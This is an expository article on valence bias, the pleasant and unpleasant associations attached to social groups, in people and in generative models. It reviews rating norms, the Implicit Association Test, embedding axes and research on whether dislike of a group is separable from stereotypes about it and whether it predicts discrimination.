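# Valence bias in generative models: pleasant and unpleasant associations with social groups and why they matter for harm

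## What valence is, and how it is measured in people and in models

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. The word "holiday" has high valence and "funeral" has low valence. People attach valence to social groups much as they do to words. Generative models, the AI systems that write text or make images, can do the same. A model has a valence bias when it attaches more pleasantness to some groups than to others.

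Valence needs its own name because it differs from stereotype. "Good at mathematics", said of an ethnic group, is a stereotype with pleasant valence. A story can be hostile to the people of a certain town without ascribing any particular trait to them, if its narrator sneers at every character from the town and brings each of them to a bad end. A search for stereotypes alone would flag the remark about mathematics but miss the story.

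### Attitudes, stereotypes, sentiment and emotions

Social psychologists similarly distinguish attitudes from stereotypes. Kurdi and Banaji's *Implicit social cognition* defines an attitude as a feeling toward something or an evaluation of it along a general good–bad dimension. A stereotype is a specific belief about a social group, which may carry good or bad feeling but is more than that feeling. Asking people how warmly they feel toward African Americans is a question about attitudes, while asking whether men make better surgeons than women is a question about stereotypes. "Prejudice" can mean a negative attitude toward a group. Discrimination is treating people differently because of the group they belong to. A landlord may dislike a group and still let flats to its members, and another may turn them away with no ill feeling, to please the neighbours.

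A single stereotype can mix pleasant and unpleasant traits. Kurdi and Banaji describe a 1933 study in which Katz and Braly had Princeton undergraduates pick traits for various nationalities from a list. The students called Italians both artistic and dirty. Adding up the valence of such traits gives some idea of the students' overall attitude to Italians, though psychologists dispute whether an attitude is anything more than its underlying beliefs.

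Sentiment is the tone of a text. It can differ from valence toward the people in the text, though the two are easily confused. A report that a flood has drowned forty villagers has a very negative tone but no hostility to the villagers. A speech full of praise for a politician who drove a minority out of the country has a positive tone but may be hostile to that minority. Researchers use the valence ratings of single words to estimate the sentiment of whole texts (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013, *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*). Averaging these ratings over a passage gives only its tone, so measuring valence toward people also requires working out whom the pleasant or unpleasant words concern.

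Valence is also less specific than an emotion. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, describes a common view in which joy, anger and fear are points in a three-dimensional space of valence, arousal (from calm to excited) and dominance (from weak or controlled to powerful or in control). *Relations of social cognition with affective states* gives the example of the word "anger", which is low in valence, high in arousal and in the middle on dominance. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant and differ mainly in arousal and dominance. Pity is harder to place, because it can be unpleasant to feel even though the person feeling it wishes the other well. A valence score alone will not distinguish a group that people fear from one that people pity, though people may treat the two very differently. Researchers who want to make this distinction have to collect ratings of specific emotions separately,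 as Speed and Brysbaert (2023) did for 24,000 Dutch words in *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*.

### Evaluation in the meaning of words

The main reason to measure valence, even though it discards so much, comes from the semantic differential, a method the psychologist Charles Osgood devised in the 1950s. Participants rate many concepts on many scales, each running between a pair of opposites such as clean and dirty or fast and slow. *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential* (Fennell and Baddeley, 2013) describes studies with as many as 50 scales, typically of seven points, with neutral in the middle. Researchers then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find the dimensions underlying scales that rise and fall together. If people mostly call the same concepts clean, kind and beautiful,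 a single dimension can stand in for all three scales.

Osgood found three main dimensions in people's ratings of what words connote. The most important was evaluation (good or bad), which most researchers now call valence, followed by potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Together they account for about half of the variance in the ratings, according to Fennell and Baddeley, and the pattern recurs across languages and cultures.

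Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) criticise the three-part scheme in *Ousiometrics*, noting that one of Osgood's founding studies had 100 undergraduates rate just 20 nouns. They reanalysed human ratings of about 20,000 English words for valence, arousal and dominance and found that these supposedly independent dimensions overlap, with valence and dominance correlated at 0.49. Valence still accounts for the most variance, at 44.4%, against 28.0% for arousal and 27.6% for dominance. When they computed new axes that do not overlap, the first, which they named goodness, consisted mostly of valence with a substantial share of dominance. They argue that two other axes, power and danger, fit the words people actually use better than goodness does, and that a good thing is roughly one that is safe and powerful.

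This matters for tests of bias, whichever axes one prefers. The word "success" is pleasant, but it also strongly conveys power, so a test that uses it to represent pleasantness may reflect a group's wealth or status along with any liking for the group.

### How people rate words and images

Modern researchers usually ask people about valence directly instead of using the 50 scales. Warriner and colleagues recruited raters online in the United States and gave each a list of about 350 words with a nine-point scale from happy to unhappy. They asked raters to report how they felt while reading each word and to go with their first reaction. Each word's score is the average of its usable ratings, and nearly every word had at least 18. With 9 as the pleasant end, "jail" scores 1.91, "hat" 5.69 and "kitten" 7.58. Some raters evidently read the scale backwards, for example rating "jail" as very happy,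 and Warriner and colleagues flipped those answers.

Mohammad's list covers about 55,000 English words and phrases, about 35,000 of them added in its second version. Raters scored each new term with a whole number from −3 (very negative feelings) to 3 (very positive feelings). Mohammad averaged the scores, about eight per term, and rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. To catch careless raters, Mohammad mixed in questions with known answers and discarded all answers from anyone who got more than a fifth of these questions wrong.

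To check such scores, researchers randomly split the raters of each word into two halves and correlate the two sets of averages. The correlation was 0.91 for Warriner and colleagues and 0.99 for Mohammad. People agree more about valence than about arousal or dominance. But Warriner and colleagues found that their raters disagreed more about swear words, taboo words and sexual terms than about other words of similar average valence.

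Warriner and colleagues asked raters how a word made them feel. Mohammad asked what feelings a word is often associated with, and told raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. The difference hardly matters for a word like "kitten", but it could matter a great deal for the name of a minority, because a rater may like the group and know that others do not. Warriner's question measures the rater's own attitude, while Mohammad's measures the group's reputation, which is closer to what a model can learn from the writing of millions of people.

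People rate the valence of images in much the same way as that of words. Researchers have assembled standard sets of rated pictures, sounds and sentences, including the International Affective Picture System, which *The Affective Norms for Polish Short Texts (ANPST) Database Properties* lists alongside the word collections. Raters often answer by choosing from a row of simple drawn figures that runs from a smile to a frown, so they don't have to interpret a verbal label.

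### The Implicit Association Test

Direct questions work less well when the thing to be rated is a race or a religion. Many people will not admit to disliking a group, and some may not be aware that they do. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced a way round the problem, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that infers the strength of associations from the speed of people's responses. Words or pictures appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts each of them with a left or a right key. The simplest version uses flowers and insects. A common layout has seven blocks:

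| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers | Insects | 20 |
| 2 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | 20 |
| 3 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 4 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words | 40 |
| 5 | Insects | Flowers | 40 |
| 6 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 7 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words | 40 |

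People learn the keys in blocks 1 and 2. In blocks 3 and 4 each key covers two categories, and most people find the task easy because they already associate flowers with pleasant words. Block 5 swaps the sides for flowers and insects, and is typically twice as long as the first practice blocks so that people can unlearn the old positions (Project Implicit, *IAT Explanation*, 2025). Blocks 6 and 7 put insects on the same key as pleasant words, and most people slow down. People can follow the instructions without agreeing with a pairing. To measure attitudes to race, researchers replace the flowers and insects with White and Black faces or names and keep the rest of the test the same. They usually give half the participants the two pairings in the opposite order.

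The score, D, is the difference between a person's average response times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times across both. Suppose someone averages 700 milliseconds when White faces share a key with pleasant words and 850 milliseconds when Black faces do, with a pooled standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. Then

D = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

The difference is divided by the standard deviation because slow responders tend to show bigger gaps in milliseconds. A person who took twice as long on every response, with averages of 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 600, would also score 0.5. In the full procedure, the researcher computes one ratio from the shorter double-duty blocks (3 and 6) and another from the longer ones (4 and 7), then averages the two.

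*Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* (Velicu, Winter and colleagues, 2025) sets out the customary cut-offs, by which a score between −0.15 and 0.15 counts as no preference, one up to 0.35 as slight, one up to 0.65 as moderate and anything higher as strong. The person in the example has a moderate preference for White over Black faces. Some critics call the cut-offs arbitrary, and psychologists disagree more seriously over how well the scores predict what people do. The score is also relative, so a D of 0.5 could come from warmth toward White people, coldness toward Black people or some of each. D, which describes one person, is different from the effect size d, which in this research usually describes the average of a whole sample.

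An IAT measures valence, and so an attitude, when its second pair of categories contains pleasant and unpleasant words, as in the race test above. When those categories contain words for traits or roles, it measures a stereotype. One widely used stereotype test pairs men and women with career and home. Kurdi and Banaji report results for both kinds of test from volunteers who visited Project Implicit's website. On the race test, 73% of about 1.3 million White Americans showed a preference for their own group, though only 39% stated one when asked directly. Among Black Americans, 42% showed a preference for their own group and 34% for White people. On the gender test, both men and women linked men with career and women with home, and the average effect was large (d = 1.00). This result does not show that anyone dislikes women, since "home" is a fairly pleasant word.

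Some tests use words that have both valence and a more specific meaning. Velicu and colleagues studied how researchers at German, Austrian and Swiss institutions regard questionable practices such as honorary authorship. Their test paired the practices with words for academic success (tenure, high prestige) and failure (job loss, grant rejection). About a fifth of the researchers associated the practices with success, but a researcher could do that and still despise colleagues who get ahead that way. The same caution applies to any test of social groups that uses words like "ambitious" and "lazy" as its pleasant and unpleasant terms.

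### Associations inside a model

A language model has no response times of this kind to measure, but it does have numbers that anyone with access to its files can inspect. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, by an embedding, a list of numbers that developers can treat as an arrow pointing somewhere in a space of many dimensions. To compare two embeddings, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

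cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the similarity is 0, so the arrows are at right angles. Arrows that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have thousands of entries.

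These numbers acquire valence through training. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. Words that appear in similar contexts support similar predictions, so they tend to get similar embeddings, and a word's context is a good guide to its valence. Fennell and Baddeley showed this link between context and valence without using a language model. For roughly a thousand concepts, they counted the blog posts that contained the concept together with a good word, such as "friendly", or a bad one, such as "cruel". The proportion of these matches that involved good words correlated at about 0.57 with human ratings of the concept on Osgood's evaluation dimension. For words that name kinds of people, the correlation was 0.63 after they also adjusted for word frequency. The method was crude (it counted "not bad" as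 bad), and a modern model extracts far more information from similar text.

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. In one common design, developers first train a text network and an image network to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and to give mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Another network learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by the embedding of the user's request. If captions naming one country mostly accompany pictures of smiling families, and captions naming another mostly accompany pictures of rubble, the generator is likely to reproduce the difference even when a user asks only for "a street" in each country.

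Osgood's main dimension also appears in language models. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built a good–bad axis for Google's Gemma 3 models. They took ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and awful, subtracted the negative word's embedding from the positive word's, and averaged the ten differences. The cosine similarity between this axis and another word's embedding measures how positive or negative that word is in the model. They built 28 such axes, including kind–cruel and fast–slow, and placed 301 words on each. The words' positions correlated with American survey respondents' ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. When they reduced the 28 axes to a few underlying dimensions, the first was good–bad in both the survey and all three sizes of the model. The second matched less well, since in the models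 it reflected blandness and vividness more than strength.

That work studied a model's input embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. Each later layer recomputes those numbers to reflect the surrounding words, producing what are called hidden states. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on the hidden states of two of Meta's Llama models. They again found that the first dimension matched positive–negative evaluation, with correlations to human ratings above 0.8 on the best axes. When they shifted a word's representation along one axis, the model's answers about the word also shifted on other axes, in proportion to how closely the axes aligned. In their illustration, shifting "piano" toward beautiful makes the model more likely to call it soft. The effect was much weaker in the larger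 model. Both studies show that models have a scale of valence, but neither compared social groups. Finding where groups fall on that scale requires separate tests, chiefly the embedding association tests that researchers modelled on the IAT.

This kind of bias, measured in a model's internal representations, is called intrinsic bias. Extrinsic bias is measured in what a model produces or decides when it performs a task, such as the story it writes about a Muslim family, the face it draws for "a criminal", or the score it gives to a job application. Neither kind of bias guarantees the other. Developers train most chat models further on examples of good answers, and a model may learn to write politely about a group even though its internal representations still place the group's name close to unpleasant words. Kozlowski and Boutyline's interventions show that internal positions can affect answers,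 but those answers were choices between two adjectives, which are very different from decisions about loans.

The distinction affects what kind of harm a test can reveal. A system does allocative harm when it gives a group fewer opportunities or resources, for instance by ranking its members lower for jobs they are equally qualified to do. It does representational harm through the way it portrays a group. A model that wrote the sneering story about the town would do representational harm with the story itself, but it would do allocative harm only if the same hostility influenced a decision about somebody who lives there.

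## Whether disliking a group is separate from holding stereotypes about it

Attitudes and stereotypes differ by definition, but people may not acquire or use them separately. Someone who dislikes a group may readily believe that its members are lazy, and someone who has often heard that they are lazy may come to dislike them. If dislike and stereotypes always rose and fell together, a test for one would also measure the other. If they vary independently, a person or a model could do well on a test for stereotypes and still have a strong valence bias.

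When people answer direct questions, their attitudes toward a group are often related to their stereotypes about it, but sometimes one is positive while the other is negative. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The ‘Conceptual Distance Effect’ in the Causal Effects Under Experimental Manipulation*, cite research in which White Americans called Asian Americans intelligent but evaluated them negatively. In other work, people felt positively about the old but believed that their minds and bodies were in decline. Psychologists disagree more about whether attitudes and stereotypes are separate in implicit associations, which the IAT measures.

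### Two tests that did not correlate

Amodio and Devine (2006), in *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, argued that implicit attitudes and implicit stereotypes are separate. They began with brain research. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, helps animals and people learn fears, which often form after a single bad experience and fade slowly. Knowledge of words and facts depends more on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Patients with a damaged amygdala keep this knowledge but lose the bodily signs of learned fear. Amodio and Devine reasoned that dislike of Black people and stereotypes about them might also depend on different systems and affect different kinds of behaviour. Feelings would influence whether someone approaches or avoids a person, and stereotypes would influence what they conclude about that person.

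To test this, the researchers needed an IAT that measured stereotypes without also measuring attitudes. They tried words for poor and wealthy, hostile and friendly, and lazy and motivated, but rejected all three pairs because one side was clearly bad and the other clearly good. They settled on mental words (such as "math", "scientist" and "genius") and physical words (such as "athletic", "dance" and "basketball"), since a common American stereotype is that Black people are more athletic and less intelligent than White people. Students who rated the words from 1 (extremely unfavourable) to 9 (extremely favourable) gave the mental words an average of 7.06 and the physical words 6.22. The pleasant and unpleasant words in the attitude test were much further apart, at 7.93 and 1.75.

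In Study 1, 151 White American psychology students took both tests. On average, they associated Black faces with unpleasant words (D = 0.51) and with physical words (D = 0.17). But their scores on the two tests barely correlated (r = 0.06), so students who showed a strong dislike were hardly more likely than others to show a strong stereotype. With a sample this size, the result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.10 to 0.22, and random error in both tests would hide part of any real link, so dislike and stereotyping could still be modestly related.

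Studies 2 and 3 examined whether the two tests predicted different things. In Study 2, 36 White students read an essay with some spelling and grammatical errors, supposedly by a 19-year-old African American student from Milwaukee. They rated the writer's traits and how much they would like to get to know him, then took both tests. Their scores on the two tests again did not correlate significantly (r = 0.16).

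In Study 3, 43 students took the two tests. Several weeks later, 23 of them returned for what they thought was an unrelated experiment, and 21 of these provided complete data. Each expected to work with a partner, whom the experimenter called Darnell Stewart or Tyrone Washington to suggest that he was African American. The students predicted how well they and the partner would do on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and on quizzes about sport and popular culture. The experimenter then asked each student to wait in a row of eight chairs, with the partner's coat and backpack on the end one, and secretly noted where the student sat. On average, students sat 1.7 chairs from the partner's belongings. Scores on the two tests were again uncorrelated (r = 0.02).

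| Study | Outcome | Attitude test | Stereotype test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stereotypic ratings of the writer's traits | −0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Wish to befriend the writer | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Stereotypic expectations of the partner's performance | −0.25 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Distance from the partner's belongings | 0.44 | −0.09 |

The numbers are standardised regression coefficients. Each gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation on that test when the score on the other test is held constant. As Amodio and Devine predicted, the attitude test was related to friendship and seating, and the stereotype test to ratings and expectations. The result for trait ratings is the hardest to explain by a single underlying bias. If anything, people who disliked Black people rated the writer slightly better, even though one would expect dislike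 to worsen his ratings on the traits used, which were lazy, dishonest, unintelligent and (scored in reverse) trustworthy.

However, these samples are very small, and the results for attitudes are borderline. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The figure was 8% for the wish for friendship and about 5% for seating distance. In Study 2, students with higher scores on the attitude test also reported colder feelings toward African Americans, again with a figure of about 5%. With 21 people and a coefficient of 0.44, the true value could easily be near zero or above 0.7.

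Amodio and Devine reply that low statistical power cannot explain the pattern, because wherever one test failed to predict an outcome, the other succeeded. But one coefficient can be significant and another not, even when the two don't reliably differ, and Amodio and Devine report no test of the difference. The stereotype test also predicted only how students rated the partner relative to themselves, not how well they expected him to do in absolute terms.

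The stereotype test predicted only judgments about people. Amodio and Devine also asked the students in Study 3 to divide the tasks between themselves and the partner, which could have shown whether stereotypes affected an actual decision. But 20 of the 21 took one of the two SAT tests and gave the partner the other, so there was almost no variation to explain. People also mostly want judgments from AI systems, which may grade an essay or estimate how well an applicant will do a job but don't have to choose where to sit. If the separation is real and carries over to models, stereotypes would be more likely than valence bias to distort these judgments. Valence bias might matter more for how warmly a chatbot treats the person it is talking to.

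### Stereotypes that are themselves unpleasant

In *Evidence for Racial Prejudice at the Implicit Level*, Wittenbrink, Judd and Park (1997) had earlier tried to separate stereotypes from prejudice with a different task. They flashed the word "black" or "white" on a screen for 15 milliseconds, too briefly for people to read it, and then showed a string of letters. Participants pressed a key to indicate whether the letters formed a word. People usually recognise a word faster after a related one, such as "butter" after "bread". Some of the words were traits stereotypic of Black people and others were traits stereotypic of White people, and half of each set were pleasant. The table shows how many milliseconds faster 88 students recognised the traits after each flashed word than after a row of Xs.

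| Traits | After "black" | After "white" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, stereotypic of Black people | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| Unpleasant, stereotypic of Black people | 17.7 | 3.9 |
| Pleasant, stereotypic of White people | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Unpleasant, stereotypic of White people | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The word "black" clearly sped up the students' responses only to traits that were both stereotypic and unpleasant. If the students had associated Black people with the whole stereotype, the word would also have sped up responses to the stereotype's pleasant traits. If they had merely disliked Black people, it would have sped up responses to unpleasant traits of every kind. Wittenbrink and colleagues concluded that they could not draw a strong distinction between stereotyping and prejudice in their data.

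Kurdi, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between implicit intergroup attitudes and beliefs*, found broader evidence that implicit attitudes towards groups are tightly connected to implicit beliefs about them. On IATs, people who liked a group more tended to hold more favourable implicit beliefs about it. In an experiment, changing how much people liked a group also changed those beliefs. In a large archive of text, groups whose names had embeddings close to those of pleasant words also tended to be close to words for good traits. Kurdi, Mann and colleagues suggest that attitudes and beliefs may differ when people are asked about them directly only because people stop to think about their answers.

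The choice of trait words can explain much of the conflict with Amodio and Devine, because a stereotype test partly measures attitude when its two sets of words differ a lot in valence. If one set is "lazy" and the other "motivated", a participant who dislikes a group will find it easier to sort the group with "lazy", whether or not they think of its members as lazy in particular. The stereotype and attitude scores are then bound to correlate. Mental and physical words are both fairly pleasant, so dislike has much less effect on the sorting. Yang and colleagues also suggest that neutral trait words may explain why Amodio and Devine found no correlation.

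In *Implicit Stereotypes Reflect Implicit Attitudes* (Kurdi, Ryan and Banaji, 2017), White Americans choosing between "athletic" and "wimpy" associated White people with "athletic" and Black people with "wimpy", the reverse of the familiar stereotype. By contrast, Amodio and Devine's students had associated Black faces with physical words, many of them about sport. The difference is that "wimpy" is an insult, unlike "scientist".

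*The Blurry Boundary between Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Cognition* (Madva and Brownstein, 2015) reports that other studies, which used traits of clearly different valence, found substantial correlations. In one, implicit liking of women correlated with associating women with competence (r = 0.59). In another, implicit dislike of Arabs correlated with associating Arabs with incompetence (r = 0.52). These figures do not show how much of the correlation comes from beliefs about competence and how much from the unpleasantness of words for incompetence. Amodio and Devine's choice of words avoids that problem, but it also excludes most harmful stereotypes. Their result shows that a stereotype can vary independently of dislike when its valence is mostly removed, but not how often the two are independent in ordinary life.

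The studies also differ in whether they compare people or groups. Amodio and Devine asked whether people who disliked one group more also stereotyped it more. The text archive shows whether groups with less pleasant associations also have worse traits attached to them. Both findings could be right, because everyone might think worse of the groups their society dislikes even if the individuals who disliked a group most were not those who stereotyped it most. For a single model, the comparison among groups is more relevant, and a model that learns from such text is likely to absorb dislike and unpleasant stereotypes together.

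### Changing one and watching the other

Yang and colleagues tested whether liking a group changes what people believe about it, which correlations cannot show. They used Chinese students and invented groups, about which nobody could have prior opinions. In one experiment, 56 students repeatedly saw names from "Planet X" beside pleasant pictures and names from "Planet L" beside unpleasant ones. The pictures had nothing to do with anyone's character. The students then rated the two peoples' traits on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated Planet X far higher than Planet L for warmth (4.15 against 2.50) and morality (3.88 against 2.79), but rated the two almost equally for competence (3.44 against 3.45).

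Yang and colleagues explain the difference by conceptual distance, their term for how far a trait's meaning is from plain good or bad. "Kind" is very close to "good", whereas "efficient" is further away, since a bad person can be efficient. In an earlier task, students describing groups they knew only as good or bad chose words about warmth and morality more often than words about competence. Conversely, students who learned good or bad traits of a group came to like or dislike it accordingly, and competence traits changed their attitudes least.

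The IAT results were less clear. Pairing groups with pleasant or unpleasant pictures affected scores for all three kinds of trait, including competence (d = 0.67), with no significant differences among them. This fits the suggestion of Kurdi, Mann and colleagues that people separate liking from belief when they have time to think. But the competence test again contrasted pleasant words with unpleasant ones, so the students could have been responding to valence without having formed any belief about competence. The effect of traits on implicit attitudes was not significant overall. In a follow-up comparison, only morality had a significant effect, and only barely (p = 0.047).

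### Differences of degree

The philosophers Madva and Brownstein dispute that there are two kinds of implicit association. They think every implicit stereotype carries some feeling and every implicit like or dislike is tied to some idea about the group. In *Stereotypes, Prejudice, and the Taxonomy of the Implicit Social Mind* (2018), they describe implicit biases as clusters of ideas and feelings that differ in degree rather than in kind. In one such cluster, seeing a Black man sets off the thought of danger, a feeling of fear and an urge to keep away, all at once.

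They take Amodio and Devine's trouble finding neutral traits as evidence for this view, because it suggests that neutral stereotypes are rare. They also doubt that "mental" and "physical" are neutral. Aristotle argued that supposedly strong but unintelligent foreigners were naturally suited to being ruled by Greeks, and later defenders of slavery and social hierarchy relied on the same division. A follow-up study by Amodio and Hamilton in 2012 found that scores on the mental/physical test came mainly from associating Black people with low intelligence, which is not a neutral association.

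That follow-up also found that people who implicitly stereotyped Black people as unintelligent did not necessarily stereotype them as athletic. So stereotypes can be independent of each other as well as of attitudes. Nobody would infer from this that the mind has separate systems for beliefs about intelligence and sport. Likewise, a missing correlation between an attitude test and a stereotype test does not show that attitudes and stereotypes belong to different systems. The two associations tested may just be independent.

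Madva and Brownstein also question the idea that feelings and beliefs each govern their own kind of behaviour. In their example, Lou and Nancy both believe that Bonnie deals drugs. Lou wants drugs, so he approaches her. Nancy wants dealers in prison, so she avoids Bonnie and calls the police. The same belief leads to opposite actions because they want different things. If beliefs and desires normally work together like this, it would be odd for stereotypes to affect only judgments and dislike to affect only where people sit.

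A simpler explanation for Amodio and Devine's results is that a test predicts best when its content resembles the outcome. Their stereotype test was largely about intelligence, and it predicted expectations about exams. This may also explain the results of a 2008 study by Glaser and Knowles, in which people playing a computer game had to decide quickly whether to shoot men who might be armed. An IAT that paired race with weapons predicted the tendency to shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, but the usual attitude IAT did not. Glaser and Knowles concluded that stereotypes cause the errors more than racial hostility does. But the weapons IAT also resembles the game much more than the attitude IAT does, which uses words like "rainbow" and "vomit".

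Some evidence for separation is harder to dismiss. Forbes and Schmader trained one group of women to associate maths with the phrase "I like", and another to associate it with "women are good at". The next day, the first group worked harder on a maths test but got no more answers right, while the second group scored better. Madva and Brownstein point out that "good at" is itself an evaluation, and that the training may have worked by making the women feel confident. This is possible, but the two kinds of training still had different effects.

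The philosophical argument is therefore more persuasive against treating dislike and stereotyping as two separate systems than against finding it useful to distinguish them. Even if every trait carried some valence, the people who most dislike a group might not be the ones who stereotype it most. Madva and Brownstein also suggest that stereotype tests may involve feelings too faint for the tests to detect, which makes their view hard to refute. They acknowledge that anyone who believes in a single kind of bias has to explain why its parts do not correlate perfectly. It is also hard to find conditions in which the correlation is zero, which their opponents have to explain.

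The dispute affects how people might try to reduce bias. If dislike and stereotypes are separate, each needs its own remedy. Madva and Brownstein expect that the gains from treating only one would not last, because someone who still thinks of a group as violent will soon dislike it again, and someone who still dislikes it will relearn the beliefs that justify the dislike. They recommend working directly on unpleasant stereotypes to change both at once.

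### Warmth, competence and a single score

Many stereotypes are partly pleasant and partly unpleasant. The stereotype content model, introduced by Susan Fiske and colleagues in 2002, describes stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth concerns a group's intentions, such as whether its members seem sincere and affectionate, and competence concerns their ability to achieve what they intend (summarized in *Intergroup attitudes and contact between Spanish and immigrant-background adolescents using network analysis*). Each combination tends to evoke a different emotion. People admire groups they see as both warm and competent and feel contempt for those they see as neither. They pity groups that seem warm but incompetent, such as the elderly, and envy those that seem competent but cold, a common stereotype of businesswomen.

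A single good–bad score loses these distinctions. Suppose people rate groups from −3 to 3 on warmth and on competence. A pitied group might get 2 for warmth and −2 for competence, and an envied group the reverse. Both average 0, as does a group that nobody has an opinion about. Giving warmth more weight would separate the three groups, but no set of weights suits everyone. *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception* describes an experiment in which people who are more drawn to emotion saw a larger difference in valence between warm and cold traits.

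Madva and Brownstein cite research by Cottrell and colleagues in which resentment, pity, disgust and fear predicted people's views on policy issues such as immigration much better than general dislike did. An employer who pities a group might give generously to its charities but never hire its members, a pattern that a measure of overall liking would not predict.

Even so, ratings of warmth and competence usually rise and fall together more than the model implies. Someone who calls a group honest is also likely to call it clever. Sayans-Jiménez, Cuadrado and colleagues (2017), in *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes*, argued that this overlap is a general evaluation of the group, which researchers can measure separately. They surveyed three samples, totalling 909 people, in two Spanish towns. One sample rated Roma people, one firefighters and one people with Down syndrome. Participants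 said how many members of the group had each of 13 pleasant traits, on a seven-point scale from none to all. The traits covered competence, morality ("honest") and sociability ("friendly"). Many researchers now treat morality and sociability as the two parts of warmth.

The researchers then fitted a bi-factor model, which splits each rating into a part due to the general evaluation and a part due to the specific dimension. For "honest", it works like this:

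rating = a × general evaluation + b × morality + error

The software estimates a and b from how all the ratings vary together. In the model, the general evaluation affects ratings of all 13 traits, morality affects ratings of only the moral ones, and the two are assumed to be uncorrelated. The table shows how the ratings' shared variance was divided.

| Group rated | General evaluation | Competence | Morality | Sociability |
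|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roma people | 60% | 11% | 20% | 9% |
| Firefighters | 78% | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| People with Down syndrome | 57% | 27% | 6% | 10% |

The general evaluation accounted for most of the common variance in every sample. But a model with only a general evaluation fitted the ratings badly, worse than any alternative, so the specific dimensions were still needed. The bi-factor model fitted slightly better than the usual model with three correlated dimensions.

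The general factor may not be purely an evaluation. Sayans-Jiménez and colleagues compared it with ratings on seven of Osgood's good–bad scales, such as sweet–bitter, and found only moderate relationships, from 0.49 to 0.60. All 13 traits were pleasant, so a participant who tended to answer "almost all" to any question would have raised every rating, and this habit would have counted as a favourable evaluation in the model. The researchers doubt that such habits explain the result, since earlier work found that ratings of immoral traits fall as ratings of good traits rise.

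Specific beliefs about a group can matter beyond the general evaluation of it, as the ratings of people with Down syndrome show. Participants thought that more of them were affectionate (5.57 out of 7) than intelligent (4.00). Once the general evaluation had been removed, competence kept a larger share of the variance for them than for the other groups, whereas little was left to measure for firefighters, whom participants rated highly on nearly everything. A good–bad score may therefore describe one group fairly well and miss the most important belief about another, which is a reason to test language models for warmth and competence as well as overall valence.

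## Whether disliking a group leads people to discriminate

A person can dislike a group without ever treating its members unfairly. Dislike causes discrimination only if reducing it would lead people to behave more fairly. Most psychologists who study this measure people's attitudes and behaviour and check whether the two are correlated. Others try to change people's attitudes and see whether their behaviour changes too.

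### Feelings and beliefs as predictors

In their meta-analysis *Legitimating racial discrimination*, Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken (2008) pooled the results of 57 studies of racial attitudes and discrimination and found a moderate overall relationship between the two. People's feelings toward a racial group, which they call emotional prejudices, were about twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs were. Feelings were closely related to both the discrimination that researchers observed and the discrimination that participants reported, while beliefs were related only to what participants reported.

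The result for observed behaviour matters most. Someone who says on a questionnaire that members of a group are dishonest may also say that he would not rent a room to one, if only to be consistent. His answers are therefore weak evidence of what he would do if one applied.

Even so, attitudes leave most discrimination unexplained. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), give the overall correlation in this meta-analysis as 0.26. Squaring that figure shows that differences in attitude account for about 7% of the differences in discrimination. The correlation also doesn't establish that dislike causes discrimination. People who have treated a group badly may come to dislike it to justify themselves, and growing up in a segregated town could produce both the dislike and the bad treatment.

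Feelings may also predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. In *How Affectively-Based and Cognitively-Based Attitudes Drive Intergroup Behaviours*, Zhou, Dovidio and Wang (2013) distinguish behaviour that is an end in itself, such as spending time with someone, from behaviour that serves a further goal. They cite earlier research in which feelings toward a group better predicted willingness to meet its members, while beliefs better predicted support for policies that affected it.

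In one study by Zhou and colleagues, 40 teams of four Chinese students divided ten places on a list of model citizens among government officials, teachers and doctors. A team's overall attitude to officials better predicted how many places it gave them when the attitude rested mainly on feelings than when it rested mainly on beliefs. In another study, teams decided how much to support a group that supervised them, which Zhou and colleagues treat as behaviour with a further goal. Attitudes based on beliefs predicted this support better than attitudes based on feelings did, but only when the team's feelings and beliefs agreed.

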